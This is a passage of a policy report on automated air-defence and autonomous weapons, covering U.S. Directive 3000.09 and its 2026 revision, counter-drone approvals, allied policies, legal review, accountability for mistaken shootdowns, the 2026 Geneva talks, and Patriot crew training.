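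Some of those programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so the cuts do not account for the whole fall. The remaining staff told the GAO that they were responsible for more weapons, often outside their field, and that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare. This matters for air defence because jamming and interference can produce false tracks. The GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case of this.

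Outsiders have also lost a source of evidence. By August 2026 the office had removed its public reports from its website and restricted them to holders of a Defense Department access card (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publication helps ensure the military fixes dangerous faults. The official's concern is plausible, since a report on how to fool a radar would help an attacker, but it better justifies withholding such details than withdrawing reports that had been public for years.

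Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025, saying that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". A crew that waits two years for a better-tested defence has only an older one, or none, in the meantime. Early use can also reveal faults that no range test would have found. These are good reasons to accept some doubt about how often a new interceptor hits, because the crew will see many of its misses and the manufacturer can correct their causes.

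The argument is weaker for mistaken shots at friends and civilians. Such shots are rare enough that a system may serve for months without one, and the people killed did not choose to accept the risk. A force can still get much of the benefit of fielding a weapon early if it disables automatic fire against aircraft. The computer can keep labelling aircraft, and engineers can compare its labels with what the aircraft turned out to be. The force then collects its 30,000 trials in the real theatre while the weapon defends people.

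### Certifying AI weapons before contract award

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require military AI systems to meet standards of robustness, privacy, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. A document called a model card would record the assessments developers had carried out, whether the training data were representative, the known ways the system fails and its appropriate uses.

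ARI argues mainly for addressing brittleness and opacity before a weapon enters service, because both come from the design, and by then the design is largely fixed and units depend on the weapon. The Pentagon has more influence over a company that is still competing for a contract than over one that has already won it. Commanders also often lack a written list of the conditions in which they should not rely on the system, and a model card would give them one.

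Supporters of faster fielding could reply that a company may have only a prototype at that stage, and that the military holds most of the radar recordings needed to test it. A strict requirement might favour large contractors that already have such data. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by testing every competitor's software on the same secret recordings, which would also make the results comparable.

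Certifying a system before awarding the contract could show that it is robust enough to be worth buying, but would rarely provide the tens of thousands of representative trials needed to justify automatic fire near friendly aircraft. Developers will also probably retrain the software after certification, before a crew uses it. A certificate would therefore be more useful if it named the software version and the test conditions, and lapsed when either the software or the theatre changed.

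## Getting approval under national policy and international law

Even after a weapon tests well, officials must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, whether the weapon is lawful and how much control its crew must keep before it can be used. In the United States, the main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. It is a policy rather than a statute, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

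### Who selects the target

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised systems, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even with a full crew watching it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may still find, track, identify and rank targets, time the shot and steer the missile.

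Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a particular model of tank is not. A weapon sent to attack any tank of one model is therefore autonomous, because the officer who sent it has not selected a target. A missile that locks on after launch can still be semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the missile will find only the chosen targets.

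The 2012 version referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The 2023 version dropped "human", but this made no practical difference because that version defines an operator as a person.

### Human judgment without approval of each shot

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats called the phrase deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

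This requirement can be met without a human in the loop. People also exercise judgment when they write the firing rules, choose the area and switch on the automatic mode, and under the directive, reviewers are to consider planning as well as use. The directive also sets out how to approve weapons that fire without further intervention, which would be pointless if a person had to approve every shot. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, by then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

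A strict rule would have forbidden Phalanx's automatic mode in the few seconds when a ship needs it. But the directive's flexible wording includes no minimum veto window or maximum rate of mistaken shots, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same gun.

Some of its other requirements are easier to check. Consoles must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The Patriot setting that reportedly let a battery fire at an F/A-18 as soon as the launchers were ready would probably not have met this requirement. A weapon must also complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input.

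### Two reviews by senior officials

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

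| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Trials with the real consoles, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon, including against an enemy's countermeasures |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
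| Correction | No separate requirement | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

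It is unclear how closely programmes follow such requirements. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the GAO, the congressional auditor, of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four reported that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project in use. The survey suggests that a senior reviewer should ask to see the monitoring plan, but it does not establish that anyone fielded a weapon in breach of the directive, because some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons. The division that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

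### The exemption for defending bases and ships

Many of the systems in this report do not need the senior reviews. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles, if they engage "materiel" targets and the attack is time-critical or too large for a crew to handle. The 2012 version had a similar exemption. The 2023 version extended it to networked defences, which may be some distance from what they protect, and to defences of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

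Horowitz described the 2023 changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to make it easier to field such weapons. The wider exemption gives Klare's view some support, though it still covers only supervised defences against objects.

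The exemption removes only the senior reviews. The weapon must still pass its tests and a legal review and allow appropriate human judgment, and the programme should document why the weapon qualifies. The exemption has two weaknesses. First, a defence system can qualify even if it targets crewed aircraft, because "materiel" means military equipment, which includes aircraft. Second, the exemption does not depend on how the system identifies its targets, so a gun that relies on a trained classifier can qualify as easily as one that applies Phalanx's fixed tests.

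The Pentagon exempted Phalanx partly because navies had used it for decades. That experience is poor evidence about a classifier trained last month. The Pentagon could fix this by requiring a senior review whenever an exempt defence gets a new way of identifying targets.

### Phalanx, Harpy and a counter-drone turret

Suppose an army also wants to buy a gun turret that finds drones with a camera and shoots them down. How the directive applies to the turret depends on its operating modes, what it defends and what it may fire at.

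| Weapon | Category | Senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, with its automatic mode | Operator-supervised | No, it defends a crewed ship or staffed base |
| Harpy | Autonomous and unsupervised | Yes, if the United States wanted to field it |
| Turret that fires only at drones a soldier has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Turret that fires by itself at drones attacking a staffed base, with a supervisor | Operator-supervised | No |
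| The same turret with nobody able to stop it | Autonomous and unsupervised | Yes |
| Turret that can also fire by itself at people launching drones | Autonomous, even if supervised | Yes |

Harpy fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon more clearly than Just Security's "arguably" suggests, because it looks for a type of target, enemy radars, and its user does not know which one it will hit. A missile that homes in on a radar its user has already located can be semi-autonomous, even if it detects the same signal as Harpy.

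A turret with both approval and automatic modes may need the reviews even if an operator approves every attack. Just Security concludes that Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, is semi-autonomous in practice because its user chooses to keep an operator in control. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. However, the directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which its makers or users intend it to be autonomous. An army that buys an automatic mode for future use should therefore check whether the turret qualifies as a base defence before assuming that it is exempt.

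### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that, but did not specify which provisions to change. Its general aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and ensuring that AI systems are reliable, robust and controllable. A revision could pursue both aims by simplifying paperwork while keeping the tests, or it could weaken the tests on the grounds that they are barriers.

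Senator Ruben Gallego objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident, so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked six questions, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had assessed the threat of such a trick, and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

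A single accident need not have that effect. Britain kept fighting alongside the United States in 2003 after an American Patriot battery killed two British airmen. But Britain had already joined the war. A country that only hosts an American base has less reason to tolerate such an accident, particularly if it kills the country's own civilians.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December 2026, no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it. In April it revised its targeting doctrine without an announcement, as Bloomberg reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The 30 November instructions for setting up the new Autonomous Warfare Command don't clarify whether the directive has been revised. Vincent reports deadlines from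 them, including 31 December for consulting Congress about the command's powers, but none for the directive.

### What should count as the weapon

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the revision's definition of an autonomous weapon cover any agent, including the software that directs drones and missiles, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that people still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or missile itself, although the software increasingly makes the important decisions. That software may combine data from many sensors, choose a target and assign a drone to attack it.

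Aegis already fits this description. The ship's computers and crew, rather than its missiles, choose which aircraft to attack before launch. The proposal would matter more for software that armed forces buy separately from any weapon. The directive covers only weapon systems, so a program that sends target lists to a drone unit might not be reviewed, even if the unit attacks everything on the list.

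CSIS goes further and suggests covering any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". Mapping and logistics software can contribute to an attack, and reviewers who had to examine all of it would have less time for the programs that select targets. A narrower rule could cover software whose output starts an attack unless someone stops it.

Just Security would keep the basic definitions and clarify the phrase "specific target group". Its example is a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, and it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack. Just Security also asks how broad a target group may be, which the directive partly answers by excluding general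 classes and single models. The directive does not cover what happens to a valid selection when the situation changes. A time limit on the selection would help, as would a rule that the weapon must request approval again if it cannot find the group intact.

Congress may also set rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026) reported progress on legislation in a Senate committee.

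### Recording delay as a risk

The Pentagon has meanwhile sped up approvals for defences against drones. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on weapons and other equipment for stopping drones, and issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use such equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's work against drones.

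The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes the September version in more detail. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials will issue interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

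The memo does not change the rules on when a unit may use the equipment, and it does not authorise automatic firing. The November corrections mainly concerned which lawyers handle the reviews. Many counter-drone systems jam a drone's radio link and fire nothing, so faster approval may do little harm. Drones also endanger bases, and an official who delays a working defence for months should have to explain why.

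The memo creates uneven incentives. An official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force, but no similar requirement appears in the published accounts for an official who approves a poorly tested gun. The gun may also be exempt from the directive's senior reviews, which would leave the safety and legal reviews as the main checks. Most aircraft near an American base in peacetime are harmless, so even a low error rate could mean that most of those labeled hostile are not. The Pentagon could correct the imbalance by having officials record the estimated risk of a mistaken shot next to the risk of inaction.

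### British and French policy

American policy allows any kind of autonomous weapon that passes its reviews. Britain and France reject fully autonomous weapons but define them so narrowly that existing air defences remain acceptable. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners.

In 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence said it opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This may mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand, so a Phalanx gun that an officer has switched on to defend one ship would meet the standard. Britain has declined to set a general minimum of human control, for much the same reason as the United States. Its policy may be changing. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных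 целей* cites in one line a Financial Times report that Britain might let AI select targets, though a second-hand mention is weak evidence.

France's armed forces minister promised in 2019 that the country would not leave decisions of life and death to a fully autonomous machine. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond the limits their commanders had set. The committee accepted "partially autonomous" weapons that select and engage targets within such limits. Even Harpy might qualify as partially autonomous if its user fixed the area, the time and the type of radar to attack.

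The three policies would therefore probably treat Phalanx alike, although officials describe them very differently. The policies differ more in procedure. The American directive specifies which officials must approve a weapon and what they must verify, so outsiders can at least ask whether they did. The British and French policies commit their governments not to build weapons that operate outside their commander's limits, which few armed forces would want anyway.

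### Legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain and France are parties. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the armed services acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

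A reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For an automated engagement system, the last check depends on test data. A lawyer cannot judge whether a gun distinguishes drones from light aircraft without knowing how often it confuses them and in what conditions. If the programme has tested the gun only over an empty desert, the lawyer could approve it for deserts but not for use near airports.

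The review covers the weapon's expected use, so passing it does not make every attack lawful. The officer who switches on the automatic mode must still take feasible precautions to spare civilians and must not launch an attack likely to cause them excessive harm. The officer usually has to make these judgments before the system selects a target, which is difficult if the number of airliners nearby changes every few minutes. Planners should limit where and for how long the system operates anyway, and this difficulty gives them a legal reason to do so.

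No international body inspects Article 36 reviews, and governments rarely publish them. Outsiders therefore usually have to trust that the reviewer asked the right questions. Frequent software updates add to the problem. If a classifier changes every week and each change needs a review, lawyers will have to decide quickly which changes matter, probably by relying on the engineers who made them.

### Who answers for a wrong engagement

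A state is responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces, whichever mode the weapon was in. In practice, it may pay compensation without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on Iran Air Flight 655.

Individuals are harder to hold responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for a fighter usually has neither. Commanders can be guilty if they failed to act when they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes. This rule is hard to apply to a machine's mistake, because a machine cannot commit a crime. A military can still punish negligence under its own law, such as when an officer leaves a gun in automatic mode while a friendly helicopter takes off.

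Manufacturers have had strong protection in American courts. Relatives of passengers on Flight 655 sued the U.S. government and companies that helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, largely because the shootdown happened in combat.

Some researchers worry that the operator ends up with the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, an operator with little control over a system may absorb the blame and protect the organisation that designed it. This seems especially likely in supervised air defence, because the supervisor is formally able to stop every shot. Even if the veto window was two seconds, an investigator can always point out that the supervisor didn't use it.

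One reply is that commanders and operators still make real choices, such as whether to switch on the automatic mode. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to do so with appropriate care. If they could always blame the machine, they would have less reason to check its settings. A defender could add that blaming designers for everything would ignore cases such as the Vincennes, in which the computer's data were right.

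The accident record gives only limited support to the fear that operators take the blame. Nobody was ultimately disciplined over the Vincennes. An Army board recommended a reprimand over the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, but for an officer's failure to end the engagement after launch. Punishment may be the wrong measure, though, because an inquiry that concentrates on the last officer to use the console can leave a bad setting or a faulty transponder in place for the next crew, even if nobody is punished.

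A fairer rule is to hold people responsible for the decisions they controlled, based on the information they had or should have obtained. Suppose a turret in automatic mode shoots down a friendly helicopter after giving its supervisor two seconds to veto the shot. The supervisor should not have to answer for failing to veto it in time, but may have to answer for leaving the console. The officer who enabled the mode should answer for not checking the flight schedule. If testers had already found that the turret mistook helicopters for drones, the official who approved it without a warning about this fault bears more of the blame than either. The rule works only if the programme records who accepted each risk, so an approval process that records only refusals would not be enough.

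### Have air defences lowered the standard of control?

Bode and Watts think the greatest effect of air defences may be on what people accept as human control. Diplomats have debated for years how much control a person should keep over an autonomous weapon, but Bode and Watts believe armed forces began answering that question in practice long before the debate started. No government openly decided that supervision was enough, but later policies can treat it as an acceptable minimum because it has become normal.

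The American exemption fits their account quite well. It describes the job Phalanx and similar systems were already doing, and the 2023 version extended it to networks and uncrewed vehicles. The targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 goes further. It anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and a possible need for completely autonomous systems. An official told Bloomberg in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is compatible with automatic fire only if the critical decision is switching the system on, which is the kind of shift Bode and Watts describe.

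Their claim that practice has lowered the standard is harder to establish, because it requires an earlier standard to compare against. Armies used landmines, which nobody controls once they are in place, long before they had automatic guns. Buyers of sentry guns asked for human approval even though Phalanx had been firing without it for decades, so acceptance of Phalanx did not automatically extend to sentry guns. The American exemption still excludes weapons that select people as targets.

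The United States holds that less human involvement can sometimes be more appropriate. In its 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that the aim is to carry out the commander's intentions, and that an automatic function may do this better than a person with manual controls. For example, a gun that stops a missile in five seconds serves its captain's intention better than an officer who needs 15. Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, have similarly stressed the limits people place on such weapons in advance.

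The two positions are compatible where a crew has no time to decide and few bystanders are at risk. They conflict over how far automatic fire should extend. The American argument sets no limit, since a faster enemy can always make human involvement look less appropriate. Bode and Watts's argument gives little guidance to a ship's captain who has no time for a meaningful review of each missile. One way to test the American argument is to ask for evidence, for each new use, that automatic fire carries out commanders' intentions better than a well-informed crew would. If officials instead point out that Phalanx already works this way, they are relying on precedent, and Bode and Watts's criticism applies.

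### The 2026 Geneva conference

Countries have tried to agree on a common limit through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a new protocol. They have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). However, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the members' review conference in November 2026, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The group did not settle whether the instrument should be legally binding.

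The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November after overnight talks. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The instrument could become a binding protocol or a set of voluntary commitments. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The agreement places no new restriction on any weapon.

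Supporters of a treaty had wanted much more. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Stop Killer Robots afterwards called the result "watered-down". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, saw the result as a significant achievement that kept a binding treaty possible, though the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

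LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stronger limits on autonomous weapons by dragging out UN talks, and that the United States did not support a binding agreement. Both countries argued in earlier talks that existing law already covers these weapons. It does, but it does not specify how much control an operator must keep, and treaty supporters want to fill that gap.

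Over 100 states favoured a treaty, according to LB.ua, and Ukraine was among those that supported or were open to a protocol. The Red Cross says 163 states in October backed a UN resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The two figures may measure different things, since a state can want negotiations without having decided that the result should be binding. Neither level of support is enough under the consensus rule. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

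The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal would probably leave Phalanx in service, with limits on where and when crews may use the automatic mode. It would ban automatic fire by a sentry gun such as the Super aEgis II, because the gun targets people. Harpy would be a harder case, since it targets radars but searches a wide area without supervision. A counter-drone turret with a trained classifier might be banned or only restricted, depending on how predictable the drafters required a weapon to be and how a government would have to prove it.

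## Training the crew and keeping its skills

A crew can supervise an automatic weapon only if it can tell when to step in. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, watched the Army prepare Patriot crews for this job over several decades. He concluded that the Army had taught them to operate the equipment but not to judge its output.

### Hawley's years with Patriot

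Hawley had served as an air-defence officer and earned a doctorate in psychology before he joined the Patriot studies in the late 1970s. Some in the Army already wanted crews to use automatic mode routinely, but his team's work suggested that it was unsuitable against aircraft, so he doubted that mode from the start. He later became less optimistic about the broader question of whether people can reliably supervise such a system at all.

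In 1992 he read the research on people and automation and decided that the Army was heading for trouble. He recalls in his CNAS account that he urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, and wrote a paper to support his case, but failed to persuade them. Meanwhile, the Army cut crew training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked how Patriot crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading the inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the failures to decisions others had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but developers had not fully corrected the problem, and operators'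 training never included a warning about it.

A warrant officer who had worked on the Army's inquiry told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is the only source for this remark. He concedes that researchers in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error people will make but poor at predicting when or how often. A commander who accepted his warning in 1992 would therefore have had to weigh an unknown number of mistaken shots against the missiles that automatic mode could stop.

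Events after 2003 discouraged Hawley further. In 2006 the Army tested new software, PDB-6, meant to correct many of the faults behind the shootdowns, but mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft still occurred far too often in the test. By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what an adequately trained supervisor would be, and he called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects.

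### Why automation demands more skill

Hawley argues that automation changes the kind of skill a weapon's operators need and often increases the amount. In automatic mode, operators no longer handle ordinary tracks, but they still have to notice the unusual one that the software gets wrong. To do that, they need to know how the software classifies tracks and what evidence could contradict it. They also get less practice, because operators used to learn by handling ordinary tracks.

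Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain why learning on an automated system is hardest for beginners. Trainees on a manual system can progress from simple situations to difficult ones, but an automated system handles the simple ones itself, and its software may filter out the details that would teach a beginner to recognise a threat. They leave open whether operators should first learn on less automated equipment.

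Experienced operators can lose skill too. Kahn and colleagues describe this problem among airline pilots. Automation has made flying much safer, but pilots now take control in complicated situations less often and may do it less well when they have to. A Patriot operator who has always worked in automatic mode would be in a similar position if a fault or an order forced the battery back to semi-automatic mode.

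The Army's inquiry into the shootdowns criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Drills suit tasks with a fixed sequence that an instructor can time, such as setting up a battery at a new site, but an air battle has no such sequence, and two crews may reach the right result in different ways. An operator can learn to press the right buttons quickly and in order when the screen shows an anti-radiation missile, without ever asking whether a returning jet would look the same. Hawley and his co-authors warn that a trainee could pass every separate task and still not know how to fight the battle.

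Hawley and Mares want to keep drills and have crews master routine operations before moving on to ambiguous ones, because an operator who has to hunt for a switch has less time to think. Quick judgement also comes from practice. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) draws on the psychologist Gary Klein's work on how experts decide under time pressure. According to Klein, experts seldom list and compare options. They recognise a pattern, recall a response that has worked before and imagine how it would turn out this time.

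People who decide by recognising patterns can also recognise the wrong one. The crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter. More practice against attackers might have made that mistake more likely, so crews also need to practise on harmless aircraft that look like threats.

### What the Army's researchers recommended

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco wanted trainers to begin with a fresh study of the operator's job instead of updating an old list of tasks. Scenarios should then require the decisions that matter most, and standards should cover the whole job as well as its separate tasks. They also wanted expert instructors who could teach, and reviews after each exercise that explained why a decision was right or wrong. Once crews had mastered the basics, they should face confusing scenarios with surprises, as the Defense Science Board had also recommended.

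The most expensive recommendation was to let trainees take as long as they needed. The report compared the Army's training times with those of two other organisations.

| Job | Time to qualify | How people spend it |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of school, then as little as 4 in a unit |
| U.S. Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | 19 weeks of school, over half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
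| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with service in junior roles |
| U.S. civilian air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

The report also cites a rule of thumb that a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. At that pace, eight or nine months of training is 1,700 to 1,900 hours. The enlisted operators' figure includes their maintenance lessons.

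These comparisons make the American training look short but don't establish how long it should be. Israeli officers first serve as enlisted operators, which accounts for part of their 31 months. The 5,000-hour rule comes from research on other skills. The report gives no error rates for the three organisations and explicitly does not claim that either of the other two has found the right length.

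The Army adopted some of the recommendations, mostly those it could fit into its existing courses.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Train for surprises and for errors by the system | Partly adopted. By 2017 trainees faced incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query the system's classifications |
| Replace drills with practice in judgement | Started. The Army began revising school and unit training, but by 2017 most changes were additions to older courses |
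| Lengthen training | Not adopted. By 2017 courses were not substantially longer |
| Keep people at the console for longer | Not adopted by 2017 |

Hawley's team had also asked the Army to reconsider who decides to fire. In the 2006 test the Army tried a Fire Coordination Center, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough. By 2017 it had added more oversight of engagement decisions. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, by Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, describes another Army effort, a computer-based trainer for the decisions that Patriot crews make.

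Most of this history comes from Hawley, who was judging how well the Army had followed his own advice. The Army Evaluation Center's findings support him on one important point, that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided for. Even so, according to Hawley, the request to release the software to units mostly ignored the training problems.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

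Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis to show that an organisation can build automation bias into its routines. The two systems have very similar functions, but the Army and Navy used them differently.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Automatic mode was the default in 2002 guidance | Prefers decisions by people, though automatic modes are available |
| Staffing | Two people in the battery's control van | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track |
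| Training | Drills, and trust in the system | A 1991 manual warned that IFF could fail and called training "never-ending" |
| Certification | Crews qualified on routine scenarios | Fleet commanders certify ships for deployment |
| Mistaken shootdowns | Two in 2003 | One in 1988 and one in 2024 |

The evidence for the two columns is uneven. Kahn and colleagues draw much of their account of the Army from inquiries into what its crews did, but much of their account of the Navy from a training manual, which shows what the Navy intended. An inquiry into an Aegis accident might have found the same gap between the manual and practice.

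A month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Gettysburg shot down an American jet. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. Kahn and colleagues associate this error with the Army, but this crew made it despite a preference for human decisions.

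After Vincennes, the Navy spent more than ten years on research, which concluded that crews needed to train as teams and practise making decisions in ambiguous situations. The Gettysburg investigators still found too little joint training and too little willingness to challenge a superior. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes "a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment" behind the accident. A senior Navy official told reporters that commanders certify ships to deploy only if the ships are "manned, trained and equipped". If so, certification did not ensure that the cruiser was ready to work with its carrier group.

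Comparing the Army and Navy can show that technology alone does not determine how people use a weapon, since the two services gave similar machines different roles. The Army's own history supports this, because the Army first told Patriot units to avoid automatic mode and later made it the default.

The comparison cannot show that the Navy's approach is safer. The Navy's two mistaken shootdowns happened 36 years apart and the Army's within two weeks, but comparing their rates would require knowing how many engagements each service had and how many friendly aircraft came within range. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 (18 per cent) were mistakes, but with so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The two services also had different jobs, since Patriot crews were defending land against ballistic missiles beneath tens of thousands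 of friendly flights. A better test would give similar crews the same raids in a simulator, with automatic mode as the default for half the crews.

### A training programme in five steps

Training should start with how the system fails. For each function, crews need to know when it errs, why, and how to detect the error. Patriot crews, for example, would learn that friendly jets can match the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Some laboratory evidence supports this approach. The 2006 Army report cites work by Wickens and colleagues in which people could manage imperfect automation if they were warned what kind of errors to expect and why. However, automation that was right less than 75 per cent of the time was worse than none. According to the report, even well-prepared operators probably cannot always adjust their trust to the situation in battle.

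Instructors should then plant wrong identifications in exercises without warning the crew. They should vary the type of error, because a crew that has seen the Tornado case five times may learn only to spot Tornados. According to the 2006 report, an abnormal event becomes routine once it is added to the training programme, and a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group. In later software tests, Patriot crews had particular trouble when events departed from the script. This suggests they needed such practice, but it does not show that the practice works. The Army reports of 2006 and 2007 describe no trial comparing crews trained with and without planted errors.

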